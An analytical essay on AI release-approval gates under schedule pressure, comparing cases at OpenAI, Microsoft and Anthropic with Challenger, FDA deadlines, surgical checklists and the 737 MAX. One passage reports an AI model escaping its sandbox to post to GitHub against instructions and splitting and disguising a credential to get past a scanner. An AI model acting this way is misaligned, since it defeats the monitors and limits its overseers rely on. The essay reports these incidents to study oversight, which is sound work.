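OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also said it would start treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was subjective and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. Under these criteria, the testers' unease about GPT-4o could have been enough to stop the launch, but somebody would still have had to decide that it was serious. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often such concerns have blocked a launch since.

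### What lies outside the approver's view

A model can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with a model the company built to work alone for long periods. During one internal test, staff gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, but the challenge's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After about an hour, the model found a flaw in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

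OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the model's work, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. This leak may have been useful, but if the submission had contained a trade secret, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together later. Someone who approved each action separately could have missed what the model was doing.

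OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had missed these problems. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent these problems, although what staff learned could help a later approver. OpenAI also required alignment tests and a period of restricted use before making Astra widely available to staff as a coding agent.

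Some harms become visible only after millions of people have used a model for months. A tester can notice in an afternoon that a model is flattering, but not what a year of flattery does to someone who relies on the model for personal advice. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI argues that it can deal with many risks of political manipulation better by monitoring use after release than by testing the model beforehand. That may be right, but it leaves a release approver with little evidence about those risks.

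A developer can also change the product after approval. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to do something unwanted than a chatbot that answers one question. A week earlier, OpenAI had corrected Astra's scores on a health test because the original test was misconfigured. An approver may therefore need to reconsider a decision when the evidence changes, even if the model is the same.

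Published weights are the hardest case because nobody can recall them. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason when he postponed a downloadable model to run more safety tests. Users may also be able to remove the safeguards, so an approver should judge a downloadable model by what it can do without them. For a model like Astra, the relevant score on the laboratory test would be closer to 90% than 63%.

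### Staged release

Developers can catch some problems that tests miss by giving a model to a few users first. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that OpenAI would offer Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days". In a few days, users can find obvious faults and safeguards that interrupt legitimate work, but not harms that develop slowly.

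The number of users also matters. Joan Pryce at Tarn, the invented company from earlier, approved the new code feature for forty customers first. Suppose each customer gives the model 50 tasks a day for two weeks, which makes 28,000 tasks across all forty. The following table gives the chance that a problem occurs at least once in those two weeks, for different numbers of customers.

| Customers | Fault in 1 of 10,000 tasks | Problem affecting 1 in 1,000 customers |
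|---|---|---|
| 40 | 94% | 4% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | 99% |

Forty customers would probably run into a rare software fault, but Pryce would learn very little from them about a problem that affects a small minority of people. The table's figures also hold only if the problem appears within two weeks, and even then somebody has to recognise it. OpenAI had already given the GPT-4o update to a small group of users in the A/B test, and the results encouraged the company to launch it.

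The first users may also differ from later ones. Limiting Astra's strongest cyber functions to a few testers reduces the risk of misuse but reveals less about what criminals would try. Pryce could have the same problem if Tarn's forty customers were all careful banks.

A staged release works best when each expansion needs its own approval. Pryce could require Tarn to review every serious incident from the first forty customers before offering the feature to a thousand, and to keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back. This works only while Tarn keeps the weights to itself, because any customer who had them could publish a copy.

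## What happens to approval when a launch date is close?

By the time a release reaches its approver, the company may have booked the event, briefed customers and promised investors the revenue. A refusal now costs much more than it seemed to when staff wrote the approval rules. Schedule pressure, the pull of a deadline, a rival or money already spent, can weaken a gate in five ways:

- Testing gets shorter. The model arrives late, the launch date stays where it is, and the tests lose the days in between.
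- The burden of proof reverses. The team no longer has to show that the model is safe, and anyone who wants to stop it has to show that it isn't.
- Waivers become routine. A company excuses one project from a requirement, nothing goes wrong, and the next team asks for the same treatment.
- The decision moves to someone more willing. A senior manager takes it over from a reluctant approver, or a business partner goes ahead alone.
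- The criteria change before the project reaches the gate. Nobody has to override a refusal, because the new rules give the approver no reason to refuse.

A company can do most of this without breaking a written rule, so outsiders may not notice.

The four-factor model from earlier put the chance of stopping a seriously flawed project at about 0.30. Suppose that rushed tests cut the chance that the flaw is visible from 0.6 to 0.4, and that pressure to launch cuts the chance that the approver refuses from 0.7 to 0.3. With the other two values unchanged:

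s = 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.09.

The gate now misses more than nine flawed projects in ten. Rushed tests alone would have lowered the chance of stopping a flawed project to 0.20, and pressure on the approver alone to 0.13. The gate's value in the main example falls from $124 million per project to about $18 million, or $29 million if the approver also becomes less likely to stop sound projects. All these figures are invented, but they illustrate how the effects of pressure on two steps multiply.

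### GPT-4o's week of safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its *Preparedness Framework*, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people anonymously told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party.

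OpenAI confirmed part of this. A representative of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the tests took place in a single week. He said a week was enough but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said on the record that the company "didn't cut corners", but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

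The length of the tests is well established, but the claim about pressure from leadership rests mostly on anonymous accounts. William Saunders, a former research engineer, said publicly that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. But he had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o launch, so he was describing the company's earlier habits.

The team had prepared for a short test period. It held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited. In April the representative had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that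 the team had already tested.

The fallback was a good idea because it made refusal easier. An approver could switch to a tested version instead of cancelling the launch. But the plan could help only if somebody found the problem within the week and the advisers recognised it in the time left.

Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic danger. The case is therefore evidence that the check was weaker, but not that a longer check would have prevented harm. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

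### From months to days

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing further. Testers who once had months now had days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the work told the Financial Times that tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. A current tester called the change reckless.

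TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) also reports that some testers had received less advanced versions than the ones OpenAI later released. An approver who relies on such tests is partly judging a different version from the one being released. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

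Eight sources are more credible than one, but all eight were anonymous, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how long it tests each model. The company's best defence is automation. Four days after the report, it said it had built a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, and that experts would still do "deep dives" to check that the tests measured the right things.

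Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a certain flaw, and have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. Their chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is 95% for six months and 11% for a week. If automation makes them five times faster, their chance in a week rises to 44%. Automation would have to make them about 26 times faster to reach 95% in a week.

That sort of gain is possible for tests that run thousands of similar attempts, but much less likely for work that depends on an expert noticing something odd, thinking about it and then asking a better question.

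Short test periods continued in 2026, when Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own tests of the model were far larger, and the short period may have been unrelated to the launch date.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review and approve frontier models before their first release. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any legal requirement, and had used them to review GPT-4.

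But in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on real users in India through its search engine, Bing, without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. The investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

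Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests, but later confirmed it. The accounts of OpenAI's advice against the tests, and of what its directors knew, come from journalists' sources. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says that Altman failed to tell the directors about the tests, and that he told them the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

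The board could refuse approval, but Microsoft was evidently able to run the test without it. OpenAI's later Control Room, by contrast, denies a research job's requests to a model if the job has no approved safety case.

None of these accounts establishes that a deadline caused the breach. Microsoft was in a hurry to add GPT-4 to Bing. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on an unreleased version of the model. Commercial haste is a plausible explanation for the Indian test too, but that is an inference.

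Murati later described a different way around a safety board. She testified in a May 2026 deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal review. She said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous remark, though it is still one person's account. She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit origins. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati was right about the lawyers.

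If she was, the approver would have needed only one phone call to the legal department. A rule that exemptions must come in writing from whoever grants them would have had the same effect.

In 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sped up the testing and launch of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That August, the company was more careful with xAI's Grok 4. It limited the model to a private preview for selected customers after its red-teamers reported "ugly" safety findings, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*.

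### Rewriting the rules because of rivals

In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its requirements when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Both companies therefore let competitors influence what their approvers demand.

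Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's pledge always had an escape clause. In the first version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless and clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Much of the change in 2026 was to the pledge's starting point.

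| | Anthropic's earlier policy | Anthropic since February 2026 | OpenAI since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Strong protections at each new capability level | Current protections, with stronger ones recommended to the whole industry | Protections tied to the High and Critical thresholds |
| Effect of rivals | Weaker rivals could justify lowering protections | Stronger rivals, or a clear lead over them, can justify raising protections | Weaker rivals can justify adjusting requirements |
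| Main condition | Make the case to the US government for regulation | Publish the remaining risk and the reasons for going ahead | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective |

Williams and Freund describe competition as Anthropic's main reason. If Anthropic stopped to build protections while others carried on, less careful developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the protections may also be impossible for any single company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

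Its other reason was that it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish, so an approver who waits for one will only get evidence about an older model.

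OpenAI gives less explanation for its clause, which treats a rival's release as a possible change in the risk itself, presumably because holding back a model protects people less once they can get something similar elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. The four conditions are reasonable, but the company judges for itself whether it has met them. They also let the developer with the weakest safeguards influence everyone else. If safeguards were scored out of ten, OpenAI required an 8, and a rival released a model with a 5, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 6 and still be more protective. If every developer had a similar clause, one careless release could lead them all to lower their requirements to just above its level.

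Anthropic says it changed its policy before reaching the higher levels, instead of quietly defining those levels to make compliance easy. It is fairer to change a rule before anyone knows which model it will stop, but a company can usually predict roughly what its next model will be able to do, so it may already know.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, used to be a model that could fully replace one of the company's entry-level researchers. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. A model could meet the old threshold and still fall well short of the new one. AI agents already write most of the code at some companies, so the old threshold may not have been far away.

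Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They worry that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits the risk will cause less outcry than breaking a promise. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that it kept its existing protections. They also prefer honesty about its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They seem right about honesty, but an approver who wants to refuse is still worse off without a rule to point to.

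A threshold can also become ineffective if nobody declares that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued its earlier policy discouraged such declarations, because each one could trigger expensive protections or a pause. If an approver needs proof that a model is dangerous before blocking it, the approver will let it through when the results are ambiguous. Anthropic says that in such cases it assumed the worst and added the protections.

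After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported in July that the models involved, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policy was supposed to require a temporary pause in their development. OpenAI stopped much of its work with frontier models after discovering the attack, but it did not class a model as Critical until Astra in September. The experts were judging from outside the company and may have been wrong about the threshold. Even so, the case shows that much depends on who has to prove that a model has crossed it.

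### The evening before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had recommended against the launch the evening before. Later that year, the presidential commission that investigated the accident published testimony from the people involved, so historians know in unusual detail how a refusal became an approval.

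NASA had already postponed the launch several times. On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah, which made the boosters, feared that the cold would make the rings too stiff to seal. They spent the afternoon preparing charts. At about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, they joined a teleconference with the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, and with staff at the launch site in Florida.

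Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the recommendation that NASA not launch unless the joint was at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

The engineers had some good evidence. More hot gas had leaked past a ring on that coldest launch, a year earlier, than on any other flight. In laboratory tests, a compressed ring released at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, while one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. But gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. Nobody could say at what temperature a joint would fail, and Roger Boisjoly, who knew the rings better than almost anyone, admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger.

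NASA's managers attacked these weaknesses. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided in favour of launching without asking the engineers to vote.

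Another vice president, Joseph Kilminster, came back on the line and told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that a second ring should seal the joint if the first one failed. NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster signed the approval and faxed it to Florida, where Allan McDonald, Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign it. The NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead the next morning never heard about the argument.

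The burden of proof reversed during the call. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but Boisjoly and Lund both later testified that this time they felt they had to prove the boosters would fail. When one man refused to sign, another who was willing signed instead. The objection never reached the final approvers, so they could not weigh it.

A few more hours of analysis might have changed the outcome. The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission later added the undamaged flights, and the pattern was much clearer. Rings had suffered damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300:

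(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033.

This calculation takes its dividing line from the data, which slightly exaggerates the result. In a fuller analysis published in 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The evidence for refusing to launch was stronger than the decision-makers could see from what they had in front of them.

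In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the managers who approved the launch had followed the safety rules. She had begun her research with an idea similar to the common account, in which managers broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

Staff had first found O-ring damage in 1981. They studied it, decided the risk was acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made damage seem more normal, and they accepted worse damage by the same procedure. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint, and Mulloy then waived it through the official process for six flights in a row before Challenger. By January 1986, an engineer who objected to launching in the cold was arguing against years of properly approved decisions.

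The commission put more weight on pressure that evening. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan's account seems to explain the six waivers better, while the commission's better explains why Thiokol opposed the launch at nine o'clock and supported it two hours later using the same charts.

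If Vaughan is right, an audit for broken rules would have found little wrong at NASA. Such an audit could also miss a problem with an AI developer's waivers. If Tarn, the invented company from earlier, excuses Tarn 5 from a test because Tarn 4 did no harm without it, that exemption may follow the rules, and so may the next five. Developers don't usually publish their waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether this is happening. The comparison with NASA is limited, though, because researchers study Challenger as a disaster, and nobody kept a similar record of launches where managers overruled worried engineers and the shuttle returned safely.

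### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drug reviews provide evidence from many decisions instead of one. A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in return for reviewing their applications by set deadlines. At first the FDA aimed to act on most standard applications within 12 months and on urgent ones within six. It later shortened the standard period to ten months.

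Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied when the FDA approved new drugs. After review deadlines were introduced, approvals clustered in the weeks just before them. The study then compared how many problems emerged, once patients were taking the drugs, among those approved in the last two months before a deadline and those approved at other times.

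| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. For example, if 2% of the drugs approved at other times were withdrawn, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be. The confidence interval is very wide because few drugs are withdrawn. In this example, it runs from under 3% to 36%.

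FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data, repeated the analysis and stood by their conclusion that approvals just before a deadline were followed by more safety problems. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published another study with the same general result. It also suggested that deadlines hindered discussion late in a review.

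Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so the difference could come from the drugs themselves, for example if difficult ones take longer to review. But then drugs approved after the deadline should be at least as troublesome, and the study counted those in the comparison group. There is fairly good evidence of some effect, but its size is very uncertain.

The FDA could meet its deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more data, but an AI company can meet a launch date only by approving the release. The AI company's approver may also own shares in it, whereas FDA reviewers earned nothing from a drug's sales. These differences suggest that AI approvers face stronger pressure to approve. However, an AI company can usually move its own launch date, while FDA reviewers could not move their deadlines.

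### Delays despite commercial pressure

AI developers did move their dates in 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days before the month of its planned release. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, yet it delayed a pre-training run by at least six weeks, so its written promises were a poor guide in this case to what it would do. It also had investors to satisfy. Anthropic says it had raised $65 billion in one funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would pause even while the pledge was in force.

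These delays are good evidence that approvers can still refuse when a launch date is close, but weaker evidence about how they behave in ordinary times. OpenAI's two pauses in training and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra all came soon after incidents in which its models had reached the internet without permission. Anthropic said no such incident prompted its own delay, but it announced the delay after months of publicity about both companies' models.

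A public incident gives an approver more reason to delay a launch. Before the Hugging Face attack, stopping a launch meant lost sales and an argument with colleagues. Schedule pressure remained afterward, but releasing another badly behaved model could also have meant lawsuits, hearings and worried customers. The public also hears about the delays that companies announce, but seldom about launches that someone should have stopped. A developer refusing a profitable release because of test results alone, after a year without a public incident, would be more convincing evidence that approval can withstand schedule pressure.

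## Have approval gates reduced harm in other industries?

Some approval gates have probably reduced harm, but the evidence is thin for such a common practice. The best results come from surgery, where staff check for a few familiar dangers just before an operation. Software companies that send every change to a committee have seen less benefit. Aircraft certification and drug approval are harder to judge because few countries let companies sell uncertified airliners or untested drugs, so there is little to compare them with.

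### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The check before the first cut is the closest to an approval gate. The team confirms the patient's identity, the operation, and whether the patient has had any antibiotics needed to prevent infection. Nobody has to sign as the approver, so studies of the checklist test a compulsory check rather than a named person's decision.

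*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, where the government had told hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
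|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The improvement at the eight hospitals was large, but the study had no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study. The fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could easily have been due to chance.

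At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% while the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, so the checklist plausibly helped there. At another, staff were already carrying out all six of the safety steps that the study measured for 94% of patients, and that figure didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain this drop, or staff may have taken extra care during the study.

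In Ontario, the small fall in deaths was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The checklist may therefore have cut deaths by up to a fifth or had no effect, but a fall of a third, like the one at the rich-country hospitals in the earlier study, looks unlikely.

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that Ontario's teams probably hadn't really used the checklist, even though their hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. Evidence from the Netherlands makes this plausible. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of 11,151 patients. Patients with completed checklists were much less likely to die, but this may be partly because staff skip items in emergencies, when patients are already in more danger.

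Leape may well be right, but supporters could explain away any disappointing result in the same way. A fair test would need observers in the operating room and a definition of proper use written in advance. The Ontario result still matters to anyone considering compulsory checklists, because it shows what happened when a government told every hospital to use one.

Later studies are mixed too. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American one in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Stronger evidence comes from a 2015 trial at two Norwegian hospitals, which randomised the order in which surgical specialties adopted the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, while the fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, could again have been due to chance. The checklist probably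 reduces complications when teams use it properly, but its effect on deaths is less certain.

### Approval boards for software

Many large companies have a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that approves changes to live software. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, has studied whether these boards help. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, by Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, draws on six years of research and data from over 31,000 professionals.

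*Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on surveys from 2014 to 2017, found that software teams needing outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. The share of their changes that failed was no lower, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, performed better. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance, according to *Chapter 7*, online notes on the book.

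DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. The 2019 data supported this explanation, but part of the effect may come from how researchers count failures. Suppose each of 60 changes has a 1% chance of containing a fault. About 1% of releases fail if the team releases the changes separately, but a single batch of all 60 has a 45% chance of failing (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), although the expected number of faults is the same. Even so, a faulty change is harder to find in a large batch.

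The survey design also limits the conclusion. Respondents described their own teams and estimated their own failure rates, and nobody assigned companies to have a board or not. DORA observes that companies often add approvals after a run of failures, which could hide a real benefit. For example, 30% of changes might fail at companies with fragile systems and 20% elsewhere. If the first group then set up boards that cut its failure rate to 20%, a survey would find no difference between companies with and without boards, even though the boards had prevented a third of that group's failures.

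The bias could instead be in the opposite direction if cautious companies are more likely to have boards. A failure rate also counts a brief fault and a national banking outage as one failed change each, so it would hardly change if a board prevented one disaster in ten years.

High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a study by the UK's financial regulator of about a million software changes. Review boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. That looks like rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that teams prepared their requests well. Testing whether boards catch planted faults would distinguish these explanations better than an approval rate does.

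The Swedbank case is weaker support for the claim in the article's title. In April 2022 a faulty change at the bank gave nearly a million customers wrong account balances. Sweden's regulator found that the bank had not followed its own change approval process and that no other control had caught this failure. Because people bypassed the approval process, the outage is little evidence of whether following it would have stopped the faulty change.

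DORA's findings are a good reason not to send every small update to a senior approver. They are much weaker evidence about the largest releases. DORA still supports having a board weigh in on decisions that trade speed to market against business risk, and releasing a frontier model is that kind of decision.

### What the 737 MAX's approvers were not told

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By late 2016 it had given Boeing responsibility for most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Within about two years, two had crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

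Both crashes involved a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. When that sensor failed, the program pushed the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had raised it.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials in charge of pilot training didn't know this, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they thought it would operate only in rare high-speed conditions. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the low-speed version, but the information hadn't reached the officials making that decision.

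In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived the training officials. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, whom a jury later acquitted.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within a few seconds. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't shared the test result with the FAA. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the regulator knew about it and hadn't passed it on.

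Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from the case that the checker must be someone other than the manufacturer. Independence is only part of the answer, because an independent approver with the same incomplete documents might also have said yes. NASA's final approvers cleared the Challenger launch without hearing the engineers' objections. Someone approving an AI release could be in a similar position if testers worked on an earlier version of the model, as some of OpenAI's reportedly did.

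The FAA could have reconsidered its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, in October 2018. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, until a second one crashed in March 2019.

The 737 MAX shows how a required approval can fail when the applicant controls the evidence. Like Challenger, though, it is a single case that people study because it went so badly. Flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, so the case doesn't show that certification usually fails, even when parts of it are delegated.

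### Why drug approval can work

The best-known success of drug approval is an FDA reviewer's refusal to approve the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey received the application in 1960, wasn't satisfied with the safety evidence, and kept asking for more. The drug was already on sale in West Germany and Britain, and it turned out to cause severe birth defects. Around 10,000 children were born with them worldwide, but fewer than 20 in the United States. Some of the American cases came from samples of the unapproved drug that the company had given to doctors.

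This comes unusually close to comparing countries that refused a drug with countries that didn't. But it covers only one drug, and regulators can also cause deaths by delaying a good medicine, which are harder to count. The drug-deadline study described earlier doesn't settle the question either, because it compared approvals with one another and not with what happens when no approval is required.

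In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what allows approval regulation to work, without judging whether it is the best way to regulate medicines. Under approval regulation, the law requires a company to test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Each part strengthens the other. A company runs better tests because it needs the regulator's approval, and it has a reason to be honest because it will later seek approval for other drugs. Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that help this kind of regulation work, and compare frontier AI with each.

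The first condition is a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. AI fits this condition poorly, because developers keep changing their models after release. After a change, it is often unclear whether the old test results still apply or whether the developer needs a new approval.

The regulator also has to know which companies to watch. This is easier for frontier AI because only a few companies can afford the training, but cheaper methods could let many more do it. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can also change its risks, often without the expertise or access to test it properly.

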